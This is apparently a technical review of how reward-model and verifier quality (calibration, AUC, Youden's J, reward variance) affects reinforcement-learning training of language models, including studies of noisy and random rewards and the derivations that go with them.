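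*Calibrated Decision Rewards* comes closer to testing calibration separately. Its two authors, who work at the company that built one of the judges, compared probabilities from a specially trained output layer with ordinary next-token probabilities from the same 27-billion-parameter model. On the policy's own answers, the ECE was 0.074 for the trained layer and 0.141 for the token probabilities, while the AUCs were close, at 0.956 and 0.943. The algorithm subtracted the group mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the scores mattered more than in GSPO.

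The policy started at 72.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and reached 76.8% with the better-calibrated judge and 75.5% with the other. With one run each, that difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and testing the same saved policy twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%. The second judge had about twice the calibration error but ranked answers nearly as well, and it still trained the policy well. B had three times A's calibration error and a much lower AUC, and training with it collapsed. These results suggest that ranking matters more than calibration, but the evidence is weak because short mathematics answers differ so much from long coding sessions.

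### Earlier attempts to predict training results

Three studies from 2024 examined whether a low-compute test of a reward model predicts how well a policy trained with it will perform, and their results seem to conflict.

The most favourable study was *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024). They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, all written by Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they paired a reward model's top-scoring answer with another picked at random. They then trained Llama on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other and collects no new answers during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

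Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of those votes. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted them better than its average accuracy, with a peak correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. On questions with known answers, AUC predicted the votes better than several measures based on best-of-n selection, which fits the results for A and B. The "separability" measure added little, but it measures how confidently a reward model can rank whole language models, not how far apart it scores correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy on the older RewardBench was negatively correlated with the votes. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the untrained Llama, within the margin of error.

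In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) judged policies with reward models instead of human votes. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data after flipping different shares of the preference labels. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, they optimised a policy for the proxy and measured how much of the possible gain in true reward it achieved.

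The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Accuracy predicted the result slightly better when the test scored five answers per prompt instead of two. The most informative test pairs for best-of-n selection compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a top answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy toward high-scoring answers.

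Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would mean if the proxy were just the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let ρ² be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings ρ² points of true reward on average, and accuracy fixes ρ exactly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

If a reward model's errors were independent noise, half of each extra point of its score would be a gain in true reward at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths would be at 90%. The actual reward models didn't follow this pattern. For some pairings, choosing from more answers hardly hurt the true reward, while for others with similar accuracy it clearly did, so the errors were not just independent noise. Accuracy doesn't show what kind of errors a reward model makes.

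In the same study, calibration error barely predicted performance, with correlations of 0.17 for selection and 0.06 for PPO. This may differ from what Shum and colleagues found because the study used Bradley-Terry reward models, whose scores have no absolute level, while SWE-RM's scores are meant as probabilities.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to give relevant, factual and complete answers to ambiguous questions. The reward models were checkpoints from different stages of training, with accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

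The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Even the "highly accurate" reward models were wrong in about a quarter to a third of cases, and the final policies were judged by other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate. Chen and colleagues also picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training time. Many of the models had middling accuracy and only one had the highest, so the best result would usually come from a middling model even if accuracy made no difference. The most interesting observation is that the best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones, which can speed up training regardless of accuracy.

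Much of the disagreement between the three studies comes from how long and how freely the policy trained. Frick and colleagues used DPO, which made one pass over answers from the starting policy, so a reward model's mistakes on later answers could not affect training. Wen and colleagues ran PPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and accuracy predicted outcomes less well. Chen and colleagues stopped training once the policy had moved a set distance. The studies also measured different outcomes. One used human votes, another a stand-in for the true reward, and the third fallible reward models. Including deliberately damaged reward models widens the range of quality, which makes any correlation look stronger, whereas Frick and colleagues picked nine that already scored well.

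A reward model's test score can also mislead when the policy being trained did not write the test answers. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combined ten reward models with ten policies and found that better reward models stopped helping beyond a certain quality. The best reward model did well on answers from the data set but disagreed with people on about 40% of pairs that the policies had written. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark closely tracked the results of best-of-n selection but predicted PPO results less reliably. Results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even when the reward model scored well.

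### Newer comparisons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found another pair like A and B. The two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, write out a justification before choosing the better of two answers. They scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one). When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the proxy reward rose steadily. But the policy's scores on science, coding and general tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

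Lai and colleagues attribute the difference in training results to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons, such as preferring a comforting reply because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points without becoming more comforting. On the benchmark where the two models scored 74.1% and 74.7%, Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons for 40.0% of its correct verdicts and RRM-32B for 59.0%. Across the experiments, counting only correct verdicts with sound reasons predicted training results better than accuracy did. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and also judged whether the other models' reasons matched them, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with Gemini.

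A reward model with a better test score can even produce a worse policy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same policy with five judges that check answers to science questions against a list of criteria. Four were probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal state, and the fifth wrote its verdicts as text. The judges' test score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

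| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The probe with the best test score produced the worst policy, and the judge with by far the worst test score came second. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly all of the policy's answers very high or very low scores, which left little variation within a group. Macro-F1 doesn't measure this variation because it turns each probability into a yes or no, while training used the probabilities.

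*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks for reward models that adapt to individual users. The rank correlation between benchmark results and PPO results was 0.37 for the best benchmark and 0.03 for the worst. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish 0.37 from chance. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the best benchmark scored 0.93, so how well a benchmark appears to predict training depends heavily on the statistic used.

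A trial run can show how well a reward model trains a policy, so there is no need to predict it. Xie and colleagues chose their judge based on the policy it produced, and the training run with the probe they chose took less than nine hours.

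## How overlap between the two classes slows, stops or reverses learning

A trial run can show that a reward trains a policy badly, but not why. Rad and colleagues analyze a verifier whose chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on its wording or method. They derive why the sign of Youden's J determines the direction of training and how its size affects the speed.

### From acceptance rates to advantages

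Suppose a policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability *p*. The verifier accepts correct answers at the rate TPR and wrong answers at the rate FPR, and J is the difference between the two. The share of all answers it accepts is

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

The scores are 1 or 0, so their standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). In a large group, GRPO gives an accepted answer an advantage of (1 − *q*)/σ and a rejected one −*q*/σ. The average advantage of a correct answer is therefore

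$$\frac{\text{TPR}(1-q) - (1-\text{TPR})\,q}{\sigma} = \frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma}$$

The same steps give (FPR − *q*)/σ for a wrong answer. Subtracting one from the other leaves the advantage gap:

$$\bar{A}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a policy is right half the time and a verifier accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The difference between those rates, J, is 0.2. The verifier accepts 60% of all answers, so the standard deviation of the reward, σ, is 0.49. Correct answers get an average advantage of +0.20 and wrong ones −0.20, a gap of 0.41 before rounding. A perfect verifier would give +1 and −1, a gap of 2, so learning starts about a fifth as fast as it would with a perfect verifier.

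### From advantages to learning

To turn the gap into a rate of change, let one adjustable number *z* set the probability of a wrong answer, *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The policy gradient moves *z* by each answer's advantage times the slope of that answer's log-probability, which is 1 − *p* for a wrong answer and −*p* for a correct one. Averaged over the policy's answers, the push on *z* is

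$$p(1-p)\,\bar{A}_{\text{wrong}} - (1-p)\,p\,\bar{A}_{\text{correct}} = -p(1-p)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. With learning rate η, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Every factor on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether *p* rises or falls. When J is above zero, *p* falls towards zero and the policy learns. When J is zero, the average change in *p* is zero, and the policy moves only because of random variation in sampling. When J is below zero, *p* rises towards one. At *p* = 1, *p* stops changing whatever the verifier does, because the policy never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce.

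Rad and colleagues describe learning with a positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors delay learning but don't change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, so a J of 0.2 would multiply it by five. But their equation implies a longer delay late in training. With the J = 0.2 verifier, cutting wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 6 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and cutting them to 1% takes about 13 times as many. The delay grows because a perfect verifier's σ shrinks as nearly all answers become correct, which enlarges the advantages, while a verifier that rejects 30% of correct answers keeps σ near 0.46.

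A KL penalty changes the end point too, because it pulls the policy back towards its reference model. The two forces balance where

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-p_{\text{ref}})} = \frac{\eta J}{\beta\sigma}\,p(1-p)$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's share of wrong answers. If the reference model is right half the time and η is ten times β, a perfect verifier takes the policy to about 93% correct, but the verifier with J = 0.2 takes it only to about 70%, however long training lasts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for its own model of GRPO with a penalty, in which random errors leave the policy better than its reference but strictly worse than clean rewards would.

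### Graded scores

The same reasoning covers a reward model that gives graded scores. Let *a* be the share of correct answers, and suppose the scores of both classes have the same standard deviation *s*. The class means lie d′ × *s* apart. The variance of all the scores together is the variance within the classes plus the variance between their means:

$$\sigma_{\text{all}}^2 = s^2 + a(1-a)\,(d's)^2$$

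Dividing the distance between the means by σ<sub>all</sub> gives the advantage gap:

$$\frac{d'}{\sqrt{1 + a(1-a)\,d'^2}}$$

When half the answers are correct, a d′ of 2 gives a gap of 1.41 and a d′ of 0.2 gives a gap of 0.20. As d′ grows, the gap approaches 2, the value for a perfect verifier. Turning the scores into verdicts at the midway threshold lowers the gap only slightly when d′ is 2, from 1.41 to 1.37, but by a fifth when d′ is 0.2, from 0.20 to 0.16. If the scores for correct and wrong answers overlap heavily, a developer should therefore use the graded scores rather than verdicts, as long as the scores' errors are random.

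### Why a short run can show no gain

These formulas describe averages over infinitely many samples, but a real group may contain only eight answers. Suppose four of the eight are correct, and the verifier again accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. It will accept more correct answers than wrong ones in about 60% of groups, and more wrong than correct in 17%. In the other 24%, it will accept equal numbers of each, so the update will favour neither class.

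These accidents cancel out over many groups, but slowly. When *p* is 0.5, the push on *z* from a single answer averages a quarter of the advantage gap, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The signal grows in proportion to the number of answers *n*, and the noise only in proportion to √*n*. The signal reaches twice the noise when

$$n \approx \frac{16}{(\text{advantage gap})^2}$$

With a gap of 0.41, that takes about 100 answers, or 12 groups of eight. A verifier that accepts 51% of correct answers and 49% of wrong ones has a gap of 0.04, which raises the number to 10,000 answers, or 1,250 groups.

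No ordinary run samples one prompt that often. Rad and colleagues drew only 16 answers to each prompt in their runs. A weak reward can still work if what the policy learns from one prompt carries over to others. But a run that shows no gain doesn't prove that J is zero, because it may just have been too short.

### The coding experiments

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, for 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with no KL penalty. They treated the unit-test results as the truth and flipped some of them at random to set the acceptance rates. The table gives the average accuracy of five runs on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

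| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The order of the results fits the theory, and learning changes direction close to J = 0. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would eventually catch up with the perfect one. In the last row, where J = −0.1, the equation predicts that the policy should change about a third as fast as at J = 0.3, but it collapsed much faster and almost completely. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer and longer answers until many hit the length limit. The training software scores cut-off answers as zero even when they were on the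 right track, which lowers J further.

The kind of error also matters. In the two rows with a J of 0.3, the verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers trained a better policy than the one that accepted 70% of wrong answers. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that false positives also lowered the final score more than false negatives did for a different kind of agent, whose rewards came from a model that compares images with text.

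Rad and colleagues connect this result to a prediction about late training, but their equation predicts the opposite, that the last wrong answers disappear faster when the verifier never rejects a correct answer. A better explanation is that most of the policy's answers were wrong. At 12.8% accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of all answers, so σ is small and the advantage gap is 1.56. The verifier with only false positives accepts 74%, and its gap is 0.68. If the policy were right 90% of the time, the order would reverse, with gaps of 0.68 for false negatives and 1.76 for false positives. So false positives may hurt more only while a task is still hard for the policy.

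That low acceptance rate also means that, on a problem of average difficulty, 73% of groups of eight answers would contain no accepted answer, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

### One correct method crowds out the others

A prompt often has several correct solutions, and random errors treat them all alike. But training doesn't keep them in proportion. In Rad and colleagues' model, let *y*<sub>i</sub> be the share of correct method *i* among all correct answers. It changes at the rate

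$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \kappa\, y_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big)$$

where κ has the same sign as J. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum of squares is 0.38. The first method is above that value and grows, while the other two shrink. The policy samples the common method more often, so that method collects more upward pushes, becomes more common still and eventually takes over.

When J is positive, wrong answers behave in the opposite way. Training penalises the most common mistake most often, so the frequencies of the mistakes even out, and the remaining errors become harder to remove because no single one appears often. When J is negative, the two patterns swap, and the policy settles on its most common mistake.

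This winner-take-all result depends on the update rule. In the four-answer example at the start, each answer's number moved by its advantage regardless of how common the answer was, so A and B stayed level. Rad and colleagues also treat common and rare answers evenly, using a version of the update that penalises each step for moving far from the previous policy. A developer who needs variety should check whether the policy still finds several solutions, because accuracy on single attempts can rise while variety falls.

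### How many random errors training tolerates

If a checker flips every verdict with the same probability, J is one minus twice that probability. Flipping 40% of verdicts should therefore still allow learning, and flipping 50% should stop it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, collects results that broadly agree. In one, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the trainers had inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model reached 75.9% with clean rewards and learned nothing when the trainers inverted the rewards for 50% of the questions.

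But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed in the same study at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4. In *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) saw no meaningful learning with GRPO in the first 100 steps at 20% flips, where J is 0.6. The sign of J predicts the average direction of training, but not whether a particular model makes visible progress within a particular budget.

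It also matters whether the errors affect single answers or whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which inverting up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Group normalisation probably explains the difference. Suppose all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong. Inverting the whole group gives all eight a reward of 1, so they tie and don't update the policy. Flipping each verdict with a 10% chance produces at least one false acceptance in 57% of such groups. If there is exactly one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than any answer can get in an evenly split group.

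Shen and colleagues reduce this damage by giving unbalanced groups less weight. If the trainer assumes 20% flips and samples 16 answers, their method gives no weight to groups with three or fewer acceptances, or with 13 or more. With this weighting, the policy learned steadily in the test with 20% flips. However, the method also discards rare genuine successes on hard problems.

### Correcting for known error rates

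If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can undo the average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict *r* with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the reward becomes +2.5 for an acceptance and −2.5 for a rejection. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 1, and a wrong one receives an average of 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

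Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change normalised scores. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that true rewards would give. They tested Dr. GRPO on school mathematics problems with two small models, flipping verdicts at known rates. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

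| J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every case, but at a J of 0.1 it recovered only 8 of the 26 points that Qwen had lost and 4 of Llama's 31. It can't restore information that the verifier never supplied. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so the noise grows by the same factor as the signal. The correction mainly restores the weight of the reward against the KL penalty, which these runs used. Gupta and Joshi add that the runs left out a common limit on update size, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected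 result by about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the setup rather than the errors.

Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones in three of the five rows. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the difference.

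Correcting for a real reward model's errors requires measuring its error rates first. El Mansouri and colleagues did this with 747 correct and 747 wrong answers from a school mathematics data set. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, and correcting for this raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. By their formula, estimating J (the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 630 labeled answers of each kind for AceMath, but about 22,000 for a weaker verifier with a J of 0.1.

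They also made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar correction did not help when the answer key contained the policy's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates. Nobody had tested either kind of correction against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

### Models that improve on random rewards

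The strongest challenge to this theory comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. J was therefore zero, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This suggests that separation between the classes may hardly matter.

The result doesn't hold for every model or task. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a general Qwen model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, and Operation is one part of KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

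| Model | Test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 |

Correct rewards gave the best results in every row, and random rewards made both models worse on BBH. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The gains that random rewards did produce still need an explanation, because a reward with no information about correctness can't have taught the models which answers were right.

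The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes a policy's drift towards already likely tokens under random rewards to clipping in GRPO. Trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far each token's probability can move during those steps. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 5% can rise only to 6% before its updates stop. A token at 90% would have a limit of 108%, so clipping never stops its rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off the rises of rare tokens and not those of common ones.

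*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports part of this account. In three model families, training on random rewards with equal upper and lower clipping limits made the policy's choices less varied. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipping reduces variety but argues that it provides no useful learning signal. According to that paper, stronger models gain from random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers, so fewer mistakes are rewarded by chance.

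Becoming less varied helps a policy only if the approach it already favours is a good one, as it was for Qwen2.5-Math. This model often writes a computer program as part of its solution, and solutions that include one are more accurate. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training on uninformative rewards raised the share of such solutions from about 65% to over 90%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what the untrained model achieves when its prompt includes a few worked examples.

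*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained with rewards for correct final answers with the models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or from more often solving problems that the starting model could already sometimes solve. Problems that the starting model had always got wrong added at most 2.1 points on any test. If correct rewards mostly make existing good behaviour more frequent, it is less surprising that random rewards can sometimes produce part of the same improvement.

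**Test contamination.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards gave no meaningful gain on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the model for layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. But the paper counts every problem the model newly solves after training as leaked, so it can't show that leakage caused the gains.

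Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. The two models Wu and colleagues tested couldn't complete any Operation problem from its opening words, yet both improved on that test with random rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model gains when it can already solve the task in some of its attempts. This rule has exceptions, since Qwen gained 8.7 points from random rewards on a set of logic puzzles where it had started at only 1.5%.

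### Separation in the policy's own probabilities

Drifting towards likely answers pays off when a model already finds correct answers more likely than wrong ones. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Clarity*, measured how well the two classes separate in the policy's own probabilities, with no reward model involved. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers would not look unlikely just because of their length. For each answer, let *a* be its average distance to other answers of the same class and *b* its average distance to answers of the other class. The silhouette coefficient is the average of

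$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette coefficient is 0.75 when two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.8 and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.4. It falls to −0.38 when the correct answers score 0.9 and 0.5 and the wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4.

After the same kind of training, the classes were clearly separated on competition problems for Qwen2.5-7B but overlapped heavily for Llama. Qwen was right 52.3% of the time on problems with a positive coefficient, compared with 6.5% on the rest. The gap may exist only because easy problems produce both high accuracy and clear separation. Sun and colleagues measured models that were already trained, so the separation could be a result of successful training rather than its cause.

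Sun and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. They gave slightly more weight to problems with poor separation, and Qwen's accuracy on the 2024 competition rose from 12.2% to 18.1%. That shows measuring separation is useful for choosing what to train on, but they did not test whether separation explains the gains from random rewards.

### Newer evidence that the starting model matters

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of random rewards so far. It uses newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. It also proves that a coin-toss reward carries no information about correctness, since with the same random draws, a different answer key would lead to exactly the same training run. The experiments train saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers have published its intermediate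 stages.

At the end of general pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. The developers then continued training on selected, more task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of that phase, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards raised this by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs accounted for nearly all of this gain, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions of the model from the same phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

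Drift would produce a spread that wide. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so even random changes could raise the average. But the starting model clearly matters too. In 16 paired runs, Mao and colleagues trained the two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, that stronger models have fewer wrong answers rewarded, can't account for this difference, because both versions trained on the same answers and rewards.

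In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every result stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A cue about the kind of task was enough for the model to improve, which suggests that training made an existing skill easier to use. However, they acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a better way of choosing its next token.

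Despite these results, Rad and colleagues' equation still correctly describes the reward's contribution. At J = 0, the reward adds nothing to the average push towards correct answers. But their simple policy has no clipping effects at small steps and no half-learned skills that a push in a random direction might bring out.

### What a random-reward control run shows

A developer can estimate how much the information in a reward contributes by training a second policy with the same prompts, settings and number of steps, but accepting answers at random. The random reward should accept answers at the same rate as the real one, so that groups in both runs have a similar mix of accepted and rejected answers. The estimate is the difference between the two runs' gains. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain with the real reward. In Rad and colleagues' coding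 experiment, where the run at J = 0 serves as the control, it is 8.0 − 0.6 = 7.4 points, almost the whole gain.

Mao and colleagues' runs varied so widely that one control run is not enough. The fair comparison is the average over several runs, because picking the best one by its test score reintroduces information from the answer key. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a control that rewards only the answer's format, tests newer than the model, and models from more than one family. Using more than one family is especially important because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

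If a weak reward clearly beats its control, it separates good answers from bad ones well enough to help. If it only matches the control, the policy may have improved for reasons unrelated to the reward, or the run may have been too short for a small positive J to show. A reward that does consistently worse than random suggests a negative J or errors that the policy has learned to trigger.

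## Why rewards that hardly vary give almost no gradient

A reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still give the policy almost no gradient. In the 17 × 24 example, a perfect verifier scores the four answers 1, 1, 0 and 0. A reward model that scored them 0.701, 0.701, 0.700 and 0.700 would also have a within-prompt AUC of 1. But with the plain policy gradient, an answer's adjustable number moves in proportion to the distance between its score and the mean score. That distance is 0.5 for the verifier and 0.0005 for the reward model, so the policy initially learns a thousand times more slowly from the reward model.

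Group normalisation, which divides by each group's standard deviation, would make these two rewards equivalent, though it can also amplify noise. The theorems in this section apply to training without that division.

### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how much the scores for one prompt differ across the answers that the current policy is likely to give:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big]$$

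Here *r̄*(*x*) is the policy's average score on the prompt. The same quantity measures how far apart two answers score. Draw two answers independently, call their scores *r* and *r*′, and expand the square:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-r')^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[r'] + \mathbb{E}[r'^2] = 2\,\text{Var}(r)$$

Reward variance is half the mean squared difference between the rewards of two sampled answers. With the perfect verifier, the rewards of two random answers differ by 1 half the time and are equal otherwise, so the variance is 0.25. With the squeezed scores, the variance is 0.00000025.

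Reward variance can also be low when right and wrong answers get very different scores. If a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a perfect verifier gives a variance of only 0.0001, because almost every answer scores zero. Variance therefore depends on the policy and the prompt as well as on the reward function.

### Why the gradient vanishes

The policy gradient averages the product of two things, the distance of an answer's score from the mean and the direction that makes the answer more likely. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that such an average can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes:

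$$\|\nabla J\| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(r)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

The first factor is the standard deviation of the reward. The second is limited because a language model turns its raw token scores (logits) into probabilities with the softmax function, and a small change in the logits can change a token's log-probability only by a limited amount. The gradient must therefore go to zero when the standard deviation does.

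Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a result of this kind for rewards between −1 and 1:

$$\|\nabla J\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

*L* is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. The bound above is tighter when the standard deviation is small, but neither bound depends on the average reward. A prompt whose likely answers all score 0.1 therefore gives as little gradient as one whose likely answers all score 0.9, although the policy has much more to learn from the first.

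Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with low reward variance still contributes little compared with the other prompts.

Imitation training doesn't have this problem, because its gradient points towards the example answer however rarely the policy produces it. Razin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning needs time of at least the order of 1/std², while imitation needs only about ln(1/std). Leaving out constants, a reward standard deviation of 0.01 gives 10,000 for reinforcement learning and 4.6 for imitation.

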